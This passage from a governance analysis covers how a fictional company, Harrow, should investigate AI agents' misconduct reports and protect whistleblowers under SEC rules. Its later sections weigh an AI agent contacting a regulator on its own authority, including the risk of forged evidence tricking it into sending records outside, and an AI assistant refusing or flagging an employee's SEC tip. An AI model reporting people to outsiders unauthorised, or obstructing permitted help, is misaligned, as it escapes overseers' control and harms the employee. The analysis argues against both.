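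The screen is useful because it lets reviewers start with the reports most likely to be true. If its errors were independent of the agents' errors, it would put 29 of the 32 true reports into a group of 69, which reviewers could check in about 34 hours a year. If it shared the agents' errors, the group would contain 429 reports and take about 214 hours. A company with ten times Harrow's volume would need five full-time reviewers to read everything. Such a company might reasonably raise the agents' filing threshold for bribery or data misuse involving small sums, but it should keep paying people to read reports about its accounts and senior officers.

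## Investigating with counsel that management did not choose

A reviewer at Harrow has read the agent's report and thinks it could be true. In most cases the general counsel would now pick a law firm, and the finance department would pull the records. That won't work when the report concerns the finance chief, so the audit committee needs its own investigators.

Rule 10A-3 lets the committee hire "independent counsel" and other advisers at the company's expense, so that these advisers don't depend on management for their fees. The SEC set no limit on this spending. It had asked the public whether it should, and the overwhelming majority of commenters opposed a limit, arguing that it would defeat the purpose of the rule and that directors' legal duties and the full board's oversight would prevent abuse.

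The rule lets the committee hire independent counsel but does not require it to. The Code of Federal Regulations also does not define "independent counsel", so the committee could ask a law firm that earns millions from management to investigate management. A director who takes a consulting fee from the company, by contrast, can't serve on the committee.

### What Enron's regular law firm missed

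Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), three directors who later investigated Enron's dealings with partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, describe how Enron handled the letter Sherron Watkins sent to Kenneth Lay in August 2001. Lay gave it to James Derrick, the general counsel, and they chose Vinson & Elkins because the firm already knew the partnerships, having worked on the deals, and could work quickly. Derrick was also a former partner of the firm, as AccessWDUN reported, and Watkins had warned Lay, "Can't use V&E due to conflict". Lay and Derrick recognised the drawback of using the firm but decided that a preliminary review would be enough.

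*Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (Baird and Picker, 2002) reproduces the firm's final letter, which sets out the limits the firm had agreed with Derrick. The lawyers would not second-guess the accounting advice of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, or analyse each transaction in detail. They would consider only whether Watkins had raised new facts that justified a broader investigation. They interviewed eight Enron officers, most of them very senior, and two Andersen partners before they spoke to Watkins. They did not speak to any former employees.

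Andersen identified two of Watkins's allegations that would affect the accounting if true. One was that a cash fee had returned everything Fastow's partnership had invested in the Raptor transactions. Fastow and the chief accounting officer said the fees were much smaller, but that an early deal in each Raptor had paid the partnership at least as much as it had invested. The lawyers had therefore learned that the partnership had recovered its money, though through these deals rather than a fee. They noted that Andersen was comfortable with this, and they did not pursue the question further.

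On October 15, 2001, the firm advised that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation by independent lawyers and auditors, though it warned of bad publicity and lawsuits. The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge from its dealings with one of the partnerships. Powers and colleagues concluded that the review's result was "largely predetermined" by its scope and process. They found the worst problems in the Raptors only by examining the transactions in detail and consulting accountants, both of which the review had excluded.

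This could have happened even if the lawyers were honest. CNNMoney's *Ex-Enron attorney* (2006) reports that Max Hendrick, one of the two partners who did the work, testified that year that Lay had never restricted him and that he had treated the job like any other engagement. A firm with no ties to Enron might have reached the same answer if it had accepted the same limits, so it matters who sets the scope as well as who does the work.

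The lawyers briefed the audit committee in early October, but the directors later complained that Watkins's concerns had been withheld from them. They may have heard the conclusions without seeing her letter.

### Setting up an independent investigation

PwC advises that the audit committee or a special committee of the board should lead the investigation when an allegation casts suspicion on upper management. The right-hand column below is a proposed design for such an investigation at Harrow.

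| Decision | Enron in 2001 | Harrow |
|---|---|---|
| Who rules management out? | Nobody. The chief executive and general counsel set up the review. | The committee's chair, whenever a report names a senior officer |
| Which law firm? | The company's regular firm, which had worked on the deals | One that has taken no work from Harrow's management in five years |
| What is the scope? | New facts only, with the accounting advice off limits | Whether the accounts are wrong, who knew, and whether it happened in earlier quarters |
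| Who judges the accounting? | The auditor that had approved it | Forensic accountants hired by the committee's lawyers |
| Where do the documents come from? | Mostly the finance group's own lawyer | Company archives, copied before anyone in finance knows |
| Who speaks first? | Senior executives | The staff who made the entries, with the finance chief near the end |
| Who receives the findings? | The chief executive and general counsel, then the committee | The committee |

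To check for conflicts, the chair should ask the firm in writing what it has earned from Harrow, whether it worked on the disputed sales, and whether any Harrow officer used to work at the firm. The chair should also ask whether the firm is seeking Harrow's regular legal work, since that would give it a reason to please management. The forensic accountants should answer the same questions and have no ties to the outside auditor.

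The committee's existing lawyers, who hold the sealed files, can lead the investigation if they pass this check. They should step aside if the committee's own conduct is in question, for instance because it ignored an earlier warning. Directors outside the committee should then choose another firm.

The engagement letter should name the committee as the client and let the lawyers hire accountants and technical experts. It should also let the lawyers follow the evidence into new areas after telling the chair, and bar management from seeing drafts. Bills should go to the chair, who orders payment of a single total so that accounts payable cannot see from a list of interviews who talked to the lawyers.

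At each interview, the lawyers should explain that they represent the committee, not the witness. The law firm Peters Brovner's *Reporting the Results of an Internal Corporate Investigation* recommends that counsel, rather than the board, issue the written report and keep a confidential version that cites the evidence. It also advises keeping drafts, because a court may penalise a company for destroying them.

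### An investigation by ICON's audit committee

In October 2025, management at ICON, an Irish clinical trials company listed on Nasdaq, relayed accounting concerns to the audit committee. According to ICON's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025, the committee promptly hired outside lawyers, supported by forensic and technical accounting firms, and notified the outside auditor. The company also reported the matter to the SEC. The investigation focused mainly on when ICON had recorded revenue, and ICON announced its completion on April 29, 2026, about six months after it began.

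The investigators found improper adjustments to revenue from the third quarter of 2023 to the fourth quarter of 2024. ICON had overstated revenue by $65.3 million in 2023 and $92.7 million in 2024, or about 1% a year. The corrections cut net income by 9.5% for 2023 and 6.6% for 2024. ICON also found errors in its cost estimates and manual adjustments, and said that its controls, including the "tone from management", had been insufficient. An investigation that relied on the people who had approved the accounting to review it would probably have missed much of this.

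ICON did not publish the cost of the investigation separately. It put its fourth-quarter spending on the investigation, extra audit work and the defence of a shareholder lawsuit into a $12.6 million category that also covers acquisitions. The income statement lists $6.1 million of acquisition costs for that quarter, so the rest probably came to about $6.5 million. That figure excludes ICON's spending on the investigation in 2026.

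ICON's shares fell by as much as 37% in premarket trading on the day in February when it disclosed the preliminary findings, according to Accounting Today's *ICON shares plunge after launching accounting probe*. ICON withdrew its financial forecast in the same announcement, so the fall was not a reaction to the investigation alone.

Hiring outside lawyers doesn't guarantee that people will believe the result. In 2024, a special committee at the server maker Super Micro investigated accounting allegations with outside lawyers and forensic accountants. A critic told CFO Dive that it had "whitewashed" the allegations and should perhaps release its full findings. In 2026, two of the company's independent directors led another investigation, into alleged smuggling of restricted products. Fortune (2026) reports that their team reviewed the transactions in a federal indictment and "a selection"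 of other customers, and found no evidence that management had known. Outsiders can't judge that finding without knowing how the team chose those customers. Harrow's committee should record how it chooses any sample.

### When the outside auditor has to act

Harrow's auditor has its own duties under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, a provision dating from 1995 (Skadden, 2007). They begin when the auditor, during an audit, becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred", whether or not the act seems material. The auditor does not need proof. According to FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms*, one court reasoned that if actual knowledge were required, there would be no need for the next step, in which the auditor decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred.

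The U.S. Code sets out the steps:

1. The auditor determines whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and considers its effect on the accounts.
2. As soon as practicable, it tells the appropriate level of management and makes sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. It reports to the full board if the act has a material effect, the company has not taken timely and appropriate remedial action, and the auditor reasonably expects to depart from its standard audit report or resign as a result.
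4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives, the auditor must give the SEC its own report within another business day. Resigning does not release it from this duty.

Sending a report to Harrow's hotline does not start this process, because the auditor doesn't yet know about the report. But the committee can't keep it from the auditor for long. The PCAOB's *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024), staff guidance from the body that oversees auditors, says auditors must ask management and the committee about tips or complaints on financial reporting and about how the company responded. Neither the statute nor the guidance makes an exception for information from software, so Harrow should include its agents' reports when it answers the auditor.

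These questions can uncover a report that never reached the committee. At Chemours (2024), a chemicals company, staff failed to pass an anonymous hotline report to the general counsel or the audit committee, and it surfaced only during the audit for 2023. The committee, with independent counsel, then found that senior managers had delayed payments to suppliers, partly to meet cash targets that also affected executives' pay. Chemours later put the delayed payments at up to about $100 million.

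Telling the auditor is risky because its staff work with Harrow's finance department every day in January. The chair should therefore speak to the lead audit partner in person, once the lawyers have copied the documents. The auditor must, if possible, question managers above the level of the people involved, which here means the chief executive. If the chief executive may also be involved, the auditor should bring its questions to the committee.

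One possible innocent explanation is that the auditor has already seen the side letters and agreed with the accounting. The committee should check this promptly, but the auditor's agreement shouldn't end the investigation. The auditor would be judging its own earlier advice, as Andersen was, so the forensic accountants should form their own view.

### Preserving and checking the agent's evidence

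Investigators can treat most of the evidence at Harrow as they would in any other accounting case. The agent adds a few things that can disappear. The vendor may replace the model, an administrator may change the instructions, and finance may post a returns reserve after the report arrives. On the first day, the lawyers should secure copies of:

- the exact model version and its settings
- the instructions the agent had that evening, including the committee's reporting rule
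- the log of every tool it used and every record it opened
- the ledger and contract archive as they stood at the time, from that night's backup.

If the model runs on the vendor's computers, Harrow can't copy it, so the contract should require the vendor to keep the dated version available to investigators while the case is open. Harrow can still switch off or update the working agent during that time.

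The accountants should then check each factual statement against the original record, not the agent's copy. If the original matches the copy, the agent did not invent the letter. The letter could still be a forgery, which only the customer can rule out. The accountants should also look for what the agent missed, such as side letters on other sales.

An error in the agent's report shouldn't end the investigation, because the report can still lead investigators to real problems. Powers and colleagues found that Watkins was sometimes right about a problem but wrong about the underlying facts, and that her letter was still "a road map" to several of the troubling issues.

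Technical experts can rerun the task on the frozen copy, with the reporting tool disconnected so that the reruns don't file new reports. Suppose they run it 20 times and the agent flags the side letters in 19. If the first report had been a random error that occurs in one run out of ten, the chance of 19 or more repeats would be practically zero.

Agreement does not show that the report is true. The agent might misread a clause in the letters in 95% of runs, and it might also recognise a genuine problem in 95% of runs. Either way, the most likely result is 19 repeats out of 20. If the two explanations were equally likely before the reruns, they are still equally likely afterwards. The experts learn more by changing one thing at a time:

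| What the experts change | If the agent still reports | If it stops reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The first report was probably not a random slip. | The result depends partly on chance, but the report may still be true. |
| They replace the side letters with ordinary contracts. | The agent is not relying on the letters, so its reasoning is suspect. | The letters drive the finding. |
| They remove the note "book now per CFO". | The finding does not depend on the note. | The agent may be treating an officer's name as a sign of guilt. |
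| They add the account that holds the returns reserve. | The reserve may be too small, which the accountants must check. | The missing account probably explains the report. |

The experts should have no ties to the AI's vendor, which has a commercial interest in its product appearing to have worked well. They also should not come from Harrow's IT department, whose staff set up the agent and would be examining their own work. The vendor and the IT staff will have to answer technical questions, but the experts should write the conclusions. The experts count as "other advisers" under Rule 10A-3, so the committee can hire them and Harrow has to pay.

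Investigators should treat the agent's account as a lead rather than testimony, because the agent did not witness the sales and can't take an oath. They can test their findings by deleting every sentence that rests only on the agent's word. If the findings no longer hold, the investigation isn't finished.

### Harrow's first ten days

The timetable below counts working days from January 14, when the chair opens the report. The events are invented.

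| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The chair rules management out. The lawyers have automatic deletion suspended across the company and secure the agent's version, its log and the ledger backup. |
| 2 | A forensic accountant checks the facts through a read-only account that the committee set up the year before. All nine letters are in the archive. A returns reserve exists, but it holds only $600,000 for ordinary returns. |
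| 3 | The committee opens an investigation and approves its scope. The lead audit partner tells the chair that the audit team has not seen the letters. |
| 4–5 | The experts rerun the task. The accountants search the past four quarters and find three more side letters. |
| 6 | The lawyers interview two salespeople and the clerk who typed the notes. The clerk says that the controller dictated the words "per CFO". |
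| 7 | The customers confirm that they signed the letters. One had since given up its right of return in an email that the agent could not read. |
| 8 | The finance chief and the controller lose access to the ledger, and the lawyers interview them separately. The finance chief says he approved only sales without a right of return. |
| 9 | The accountants' preliminary view is that $30 million of the $38 million does not belong in the quarter. |
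| 10 | The committee postpones the results, puts the controller on leave, keeps the finance chief away from the accounts and extends the investigation to earlier quarters. |

If the goods cost 75% of their selling price, removing $30 million of sales would cut the quarter's profit by $7.5 million, or about 6%. The accounts are probably wrong, as the agent suspected. But the note that seemed to implicate the finance chief came from his deputy, and after ten days the committee still doesn't know whether the finance chief gave the instruction. If the committee had dismissed him on the first day because of the agent's report, it might have punished the wrong person and left the controller in charge of the records.

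### Cost, delay and reports that get no full investigation

Super Micro's 2024 investigation took more than three months, with lawyers working over 9,000 hours and forensic accountants over 2,500, according to CFO Dive. At assumed rates of $1,000 an hour for the lawyers and $500 for the accountants, that work would cost more than $10 million. If Harrow's agents sent the chair 100 reports a year about senior officers, investigating all of them on that scale would cost about $1 billion, roughly twice Harrow's annual pre-tax income. At the 1.6% precision assumed earlier, one or two of the 100 reports would be true.

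Harrow therefore can't fully investigate every AI report, as the objection says, but it can work in stages. The figures below are again assumptions. A lawyer spends four hours checking the cited records for each of the 100 reports, at a total cost of $400,000. Ten reports pass this check and get a two-week inquiry like the one above, at $200,000 each. One of those leads to a full investigation, at $10 million. The total is $12.4 million, or about 2.6% of annual pre-tax income. That is still a lot of money, but about four-fifths of it goes to the one case that probably needs a full investigation.

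Delay costs money too. Harrow can't safely publish its results while the revenue is in doubt, and investors will notice the postponement. An innocent finance chief may spend months under suspicion. The committee can limit both harms by settling the disputed quarter before turning to earlier ones.

Enron's review was also meant to be a short first stage, so this approach calls for care. A first stage can be small, but it has to test the central claim. Harrow's accountant could examine only three of the nine sales, as long as someone who had not approved the accounting decided whether those three belonged in revenue. Vinson & Elkins reviewed the approvals for many transactions but left accounting questions like this one to Andersen. If a first stage at Harrow leaves the central claim untested, the committee should keep the case open.

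## Keeping the route to the SEC open

Harrow's agent may send its reports only to the audit committee's channel or, as a backup, to the committee's lawyers. Ellen, the salespeople and the clerk who typed the entry notes can go directly to the SEC, and a company that obstructs them may have to pay a penalty. Harrow therefore has to check that restricting the agent is lawful and that the restriction doesn't extend to its staff.

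### What Rule 21F-17 forbids

In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law that created a programme to pay people whose tips lead to successful SEC cases. The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 the next year to keep companies from blocking those tips. Under paragraph (a), in the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, no person "may take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about "a possible securities law violation". The paragraph gives one example, enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

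The ban applies to any "person", which Bishop noted in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* could seemingly mean anyone. So a hotline provider, an AI vendor or a manager acting alone could break the rule. "Any action" is just as broad. The SEC has treated a sentence in a contract as enough to break the rule, without showing that it kept anyone silent.

The rule protects "an individual". The SEC's draft had protected "a whistleblower", a term with formal filing requirements. The SEC (2011) changed the word to make clear that the rule covers anyone trying to report a possible violation, whether or not they meet those requirements.

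The rule makes an exception for agreements about information that comes from the legal representation of a client, such as confidential advice from the company's lawyers. It also applies only to communication with the SEC, so it doesn't stop Harrow from forbidding employees to send the ledger to a newspaper.

### How the SEC has enforced it

The SEC's first case over a company's wording was against KBR, an engineering firm. KBR had witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC (2015) knew of no case in which KBR had prevented a report, but it considered a blanket ban likely to discourage people from reporting. KBR paid $130,000. WilmerHale's *SEC Applies Whistleblower Interference Rule to Corporate Confidentiality Requirement* called the decision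 unwarranted on the facts in the order. The law firm argued that companies no longer knew how they could tell employees to protect confidential information.

Employees of HomeStreet, a financial services company, had told management about accounting errors. When SEC staff asked for documents in April 2015, the company assumed that somebody had tipped them off and tried to find out who, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Fines BlackRock and HomeStreet* (2017). SEC Actions' *SEC Settles Another Action Involving Whistleblowers* adds that before paying a former executive's legal bill, HomeStreet asked the executive's lawyer several times whether his client was the whistleblower. The lawyer refused to answer. HomeStreet paid $500,000 to settle both the accounting and whistleblower charges.

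The largest of these penalties was over agreements with customers. J.P. Morgan Securities asked retail clients who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to keep the underlying facts confidential. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own. The firm paid $18 million, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024).

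From July 2020 to June 2024, about 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer Foot Locker signed separation agreements that let them report to the SEC but made them give up any award for doing so. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), dated May 22, found that this broke the rule, although the agency knew of no attempt to enforce the clause and of nobody it had deterred. Foot Locker had started removing the clause from its templates before SEC staff contacted it, but had missed some. It paid $148,000.

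Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) notes that this comes to $1,000 per agreement and may be a benchmark for later penalties. At that rate, an unlawful clause in an AI policy that all 20,000 Harrow employees had to accept would cost $20 million. But the earlier penalties don't follow this formula, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

Every case of this kind has settled, according to Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), so no court has decided whether such wording impedes anyone. The cases show how the SEC interprets its own rule, and a company that fought one in court might win.

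### The current enforcement climate

Foot Locker's was the first such settlement since January 2025 and the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins. The agency is bringing fewer cases overall, according to figures in WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Whistleblower awards | $255 million | $60 million | More than $158 million |

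The SEC (2026) describes this as a focus on serious violations, including fraud and misleading financial reports. Commissioner Hester Peirce's resignation in October also left the Commission with two members, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) argued in May that the SEC was narrowing its work overall but still strictly enforcing the rules that protect its whistleblower programme. One case is weak evidence for that, and the fall in awards that the firm cited has since partly reversed. But it is right that cases under these rules are easy to prove, because the document itself is most of the evidence. Harrow is unlikely to face such a case, but it needs only a few sentences to avoid one.

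The SEC may also learn of Harrow's year-end sales without a tip. WilmerHale expects the agency's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to use AI to spot anomalies earlier.

### Is it lawful to confine the agent to internal channels?

Harrow is a "person" because the law treats companies as persons. Its instruction to the agent is probably an "action", since a setting that controls where software can send messages has at least as much effect as a sentence in a contract. The instruction also plainly stops the agent from communicating with SEC staff about possible violations.

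But the agent isn't an "individual". When the SEC defined a whistleblower in 2011, it reasoned that "individual" ordinarily means a natural person, and it rejected two commenters' request to include organisations such as labour unions. The current definition, reproduced by FindLaw, excludes any "company or other entity". Software can hardly qualify if a union, which is made up of people, does not. Limiting an AI system to internal channels therefore does not by itself appear to breach the rule.

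That conclusion is an inference. The SEC was interpreting a neighbouring rule and thinking about people and organisations. No SEC or court decision seems to apply Rule 21F-17 to an AI system.

The restriction could still affect a person indirectly, because Harrow's agent doesn't tell Ellen what it found, so she can't report it. However, the rule covers communication with the SEC, not access to information, and companies routinely decide which employees may see which accounts. Harrow keeps the findings secret to avoid alerting the finance chief. If managers had ordered the agent to keep employees from learning anything they might tell the SEC, Harrow would be in a much weaker position.

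### When the restriction reaches a person

Suppose Ellen finds the side letters and asks Harrow's office assistant, another AI system, to help her write to the SEC, and the assistant refuses. She can still write the tip herself, and the SEC estimated in 2011 that its form takes about an hour and a half. The rule doesn't expressly require an employer to provide writing help. But if the assistant drafts every other kind of letter and refuses only complaints about Harrow, the refusal looks like an obstacle the company put in her way. If the assistant also told her that she may not share confidential information outside the company, its reply would resemble KBR's warning.

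No authority settles this case. The safest course is for the assistant to tell her that Harrow may keep a record of the conversation, and then help as it would with any letter.

It would be much worse if the assistant reported her. Harrow could cause this by accident, because its agents report misuse of personal data, and a draft tip with customer contracts attached might look like misuse. HomeStreet got into trouble for trying to find out who had gone to the SEC, and Harrow could learn the same thing from an automatic alert without anyone having to ask. Harrow could defend the alert as ordinary security against data theft, which would be reasonable if nobody acted on it, but weak once a manager had read the draft and questioned Ellen about it. Applying HomeStreet here is also an inference, since that case involved people asking questions, not software monitoring drafts.

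A policy that makes AI findings confidential even from regulators is the clearest breach of the four. The SEC objected to KBR's statement even though it let employees speak with the legal department's approval, and a flat ban is stricter. A policy that lets employees answer a regulator's questions about AI findings but not volunteer them would repeat J.P. Morgan's mistake.

Harrow might try to use the exception for legal representation by sending every AI finding to its lawyers and calling it privileged. That would probably fail for the side letters, because the agent found them while reconciling receivables and nobody had asked for legal advice. The exception is more likely to cover what the committee's lawyers later write about the letters.

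Finally, suppose the agent shows Ellen a suspicious sale and her manager tells her to keep it to herself. If the manager means that she may not tell anyone, including the SEC, this looks like an action to impede her, even though the information came from software. Harrow may have a good reason to keep the matter quiet inside the company during an investigation. The manager can tell her not to discuss the sale with colleagues and add that she is still free to contact the SEC.

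### How the award rules encourage reporting inside first

Companies wanted the SEC to make whistleblowers report internally before they could claim an award. In 2011 the SEC decided against requiring this but gave whistleblowers reasons to report internally voluntarily. An award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected in a case with sanctions of more than $1 million. Under the eCFR's *Criteria for determining amount of award*, using the company's reporting system can raise the amount, and knowingly interfering with that system can lower it.

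A whistleblower who reports internally first can also keep that date as their reporting date with the SEC. The eCFR's *Other definitions* gives them 120 days to send the SEC the same information, which it then treats as received on the day of the internal report. If Ellen calls Harrow's hotline on January 15 and writes to the SEC by mid-May, her report counts as earlier than that of a colleague who writes to the SEC in March.

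She can also get credit for what the company's investigators discover, if Harrow passes their results to the SEC and the investigation began at least partly because of her report. But at Harrow the agent's report started the investigation, so if Ellen had called the hotline a week later, she might get credit only for her own information. Agents that report faster than people could weaken people's incentive to report. No authority deals with this either. Harrow should at least keep a separate dated record of every human report, even when the hotline software adds it to a case that an agent started.

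If Ellen learned of the side letters from the agent, she could probably still claim an award. The SEC requires "independent knowledge" or "independent analysis", and knowledge can come from communications and observations at work. She would have a harder time presenting the agent's reasoning as her own analysis.

A second 120-day provision applies to directors, officers, and compliance and internal audit staff, who usually can't claim an award for information that reached them through their jobs. The exclusion ends 120 days after they give the information to the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor, or 120 days after they receive it if one of those people already knew. The exclusion doesn't apply if they reasonably believe that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or investors, or that the company is obstructing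 an investigation. Harrow's chair opened the agent's report on January 14. If the head of compliance learned of it that day, she could become eligible for an award in mid-May.

These periods affect only awards. Anyone may contact the SEC on the first day, and the SEC said that the 120-day period is not a deadline for companies.

People often report internally first even when no rule requires it. A study that a commenter sent to the SEC found that 89.7% of employees who brought cases under the False Claims Act, another law that pays whistleblowers, had reported internally first. According to Faegre Drinker (2018), the Supreme Court noted that about 80% of people who received SEC awards in 2016 had too. Both figures cover only people who later reported externally, so they also suggest that the internal reports often didn't solve the problem.

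### What Digital Realty means for people who report only inside

Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty Trust that his supervisor had eliminated internal controls, and alleged that the company fired him for it. Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley covers internal reports, but he missed its 180-day filing deadline. He sued seven months after the alleged retaliation under Dodd-Frank's separate anti-retaliation provision. As SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind* explains, the Supreme Court ruled against him 9 to 0 in February 2018 because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC, and Somers had not done so.

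An employee who reports only to Harrow's hotline is therefore protected from retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley but not under Dodd-Frank. To be protected under both, the employee must write to the SEC before the retaliation happens. A careful lawyer will tell a client to do so on the same day as the internal report, so the ruling pushes employees to go to the SEC even though the award rules encourage them to report internally.

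The ruling makes AI monitoring of drafts especially dangerous. If the assistant reports Ellen while she is still writing, and a manager dismisses her that evening, she may have no Dodd-Frank retaliation claim because she has not yet given the SEC anything. The SEC could still pursue Harrow under Rule 21F-17.

### Should an AI system contact a regulator when the internal channel fails?

Rule 21F-17 neither requires Harrow to let its agent write to the SEC nor forbids it. Harrow's choice matters most if the channel is compromised, for instance because the chair took part in the fraud or someone is intercepting the reports.

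Directors, like managers, may suppress bad news. If only the agent has compared the side letters with the ledger, no employee may know enough to use the rights described above. A regulator is also a better recipient than a journalist, since it can demand documents and must protect a whistleblower's identity. The SEC's award rules already make an exception for compliance officers who may have to report outside the company because it is obstructing an investigation, and Harrow could write a similar one for its agent.

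The agent would have to recognise that the channel had failed, which is hard because it gets the same fixed receipt whether the committee ignores its report or spends ten days investigating, and it usually has no memory of earlier sessions. Giving it more information would mean revealing a confidential investigation to software that finance staff use every day. Someone could also forge evidence against the chair to make the agent send records outside the company, and nobody could take the message back.

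Regulators would also have to cope with the volume of tips. Suppose the agents at each of about 7,250 listed companies filed 2,032 reports a year, as Harrow's do in the earlier example. The total would be 14.7 million, which is surely too high because many listed companies are smaller than Harrow. If the agents wrongly decided in just 1% of those cases that the channel had failed, the SEC would get about 147,000 extra tips a year, nearly three times its single-year record of 53,753.

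Each of those tips might also count for less than one from a person, because software can't be charged with perjury. To qualify for an award, a whistleblower must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true, and the SEC has said its staff may consider that declaration when deciding what to investigate first.

For now, the case against letting the agent decide whether to report externally is stronger, mainly because an agent can't tell a channel that has failed from one that is handling a complaint discreetly. Anthropic also trains its models not to report people to outsiders without authorisation, so Harrow would have to authorise this explicitly. These objections are much weaker against a fallback that people control.

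If neither the chair nor the lawyers open a critical report within two working days of its arrival, the hotline provider could send it to the other independent directors. If nobody has recorded a decision within 30 days of its arrival, the provider could send it to the outside auditor. The auditor's duties under Section 10A can end in a report to the SEC, so a trained person would judge whether the matter should go there. This fallback would be weak if the auditor had approved the disputed accounting, as Andersen had at Enron.

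### Wording for Harrow's AI policy

The agent's reporting rule already includes a clause stating that it doesn't limit what any person may tell the SEC. But employees never see the agent's instructions, so they need a separate policy. KBR's corrected statement is a good starting point. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Imposes Fine on KBR for Violating Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2015) reports that the statement expressly allows employees to report violations of federal law to the Justice Department, the SEC and other federal agencies without the company's consent. The following draft extends that statement to AI, and Harrow's lawyers should check it before use.

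1. You may contact the SEC or any other government agency about a possible violation of law at any time. You do not need permission, and you do not have to tell Harrow.
2. This includes anything you learn from an AI system, even if it is marked confidential. Special rules apply to confidential legal advice, and you may want to ask your own lawyer about them.
3. You may keep any award that an agency pays you.
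4. Harrow limits where its AI systems may send reports. Those limits do not apply to you.
5. Harrow's AI assistants may help you write to an agency. Harrow may keep a record of what you type, so you may prefer to use your own device.
6. Nobody may use an AI system, a log or a search to find out who has contacted an agency or is thinking of doing so.
7. We would like to hear your concern through the audit committee's hotline, but you do not have to go there first.

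The AI systems need a matching instruction: "Do not discourage anyone from preparing or making a report to a government agency, and do not report or flag them for doing so. If you cannot help, say so and add that the person is free to contact the agency directly."

A thief could abuse that exemption by labelling stolen files as an SEC tip. Harrow's security software can still block a bulk transfer to an unknown address, but its alert should go to the committee's lawyers and show only the type of data and the destination.

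Debevoise advises companies to check policies and training materials as well as contracts. Harrow should add its AI systems' instructions and standard refusal messages to that list. Foot Locker's leftover templates show how easily old wording stays in place, and a company with dozens of AI agents may have to correct as many versions.

When the lawyers in the side-letter investigation interview the clerk on the sixth day, they may ask her not to discuss the questions with colleagues, but they should also tell her that she can speak to the SEC. They should tell the customers' staff the same the next day. If Harrow later dismisses the controller, the separation agreement must not make him give up a whistleblower award. He could still earn one by reporting someone else, though the SEC wouldn't count penalties that he had to pay or that Harrow had to pay mainly because of conduct he directed.

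The committee should also decide well before mid-May whether to report the matter to the SEC itself, as ICON did, because by then the compliance staff who know about it may be able to claim whistleblower awards. If SEC staff write to Harrow in February, after it postpones its results, the committee should answer the letter without trying to find out who tipped them off, and nobody should search the assistants' logs for "SEC".

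## Testing whether the channel works

Harrow now has a reporting rule for its agent, a hotline contract and a staff policy, but nobody has checked that a report gets through. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* counts 244 companies that since 2008 have disclosed a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or ethics hotline as a material weakness, a flaw in controls that could let a material error into the accounts. The count excludes companies that never noticed the problem.

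### What happened when a researcher tried the hotlines

*Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) describes how Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School sent four inquiries about possible misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies, chosen at random from 685 large and mid-sized US companies. The inquiries concerned a department that held back invoices, a city council member who wanted to use the company's parking lot, a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally, and a manager who gave a client's account to staff who drank. An earlier version of the paper, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), gives more detail.

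Compliance officers told Soltes that his first draft inquiries were too precise and well formatted, so he made them more casual. He worded each inquiry as a question, because companies rarely tell the person who made an accusation what they did about it but may answer a request for advice. He sent the inquiries over two months through web forms, or by email where there was no form. He didn't submit them by telephone because operators' written accounts of the same story varied too much, but he did call the lines to see whether they worked.

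Soltes was able to test the channels of 231 companies, and 49 of them had at least one obstacle. He found 53 obstacles, 43 of them on the web. Twenty links led to a hotline vendor's general page, with no way to reach the company's own form. Two telephone lines were dead. One supposedly anonymous email line accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone said it was a wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

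Of the 638 inquiries that got through, companies failed to answer only 64, or about 10%, either closing them without a reply or leaving them unanswered for two weeks. For the invoice question, the first reply from a person took 4.1 days on average. These results are good evidence that most companies don't keep hotlines only as legal cover. The quality of the answers varied, though. Some companies said that holding back invoices could be financial fraud, others saw nothing wrong as long as the expense was in the accounts, and two referred the reporter to human resources.

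Soltes suspects that many hotlines worked at first and then decayed because nobody maintained them. That explanation fits one of his odder results, that companies with stronger predicted internal controls were more likely to have obstacles. If companies were deliberately obstructing reports, he would probably have found the opposite. His sample leaves out small companies, which probably makes the results look better than they should. His inquiries were also fairly ordinary, so they can't show whether a report about a finance chief would reach the audit committee.

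### What the number of reports can show

An easier check is to count the reports. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. NAVEX supplied the data without the text the reporters wrote. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This fits better with managers hearing of problems early enough to fix them than with those companies having more problems, which should lead to more fines and lawsuits.

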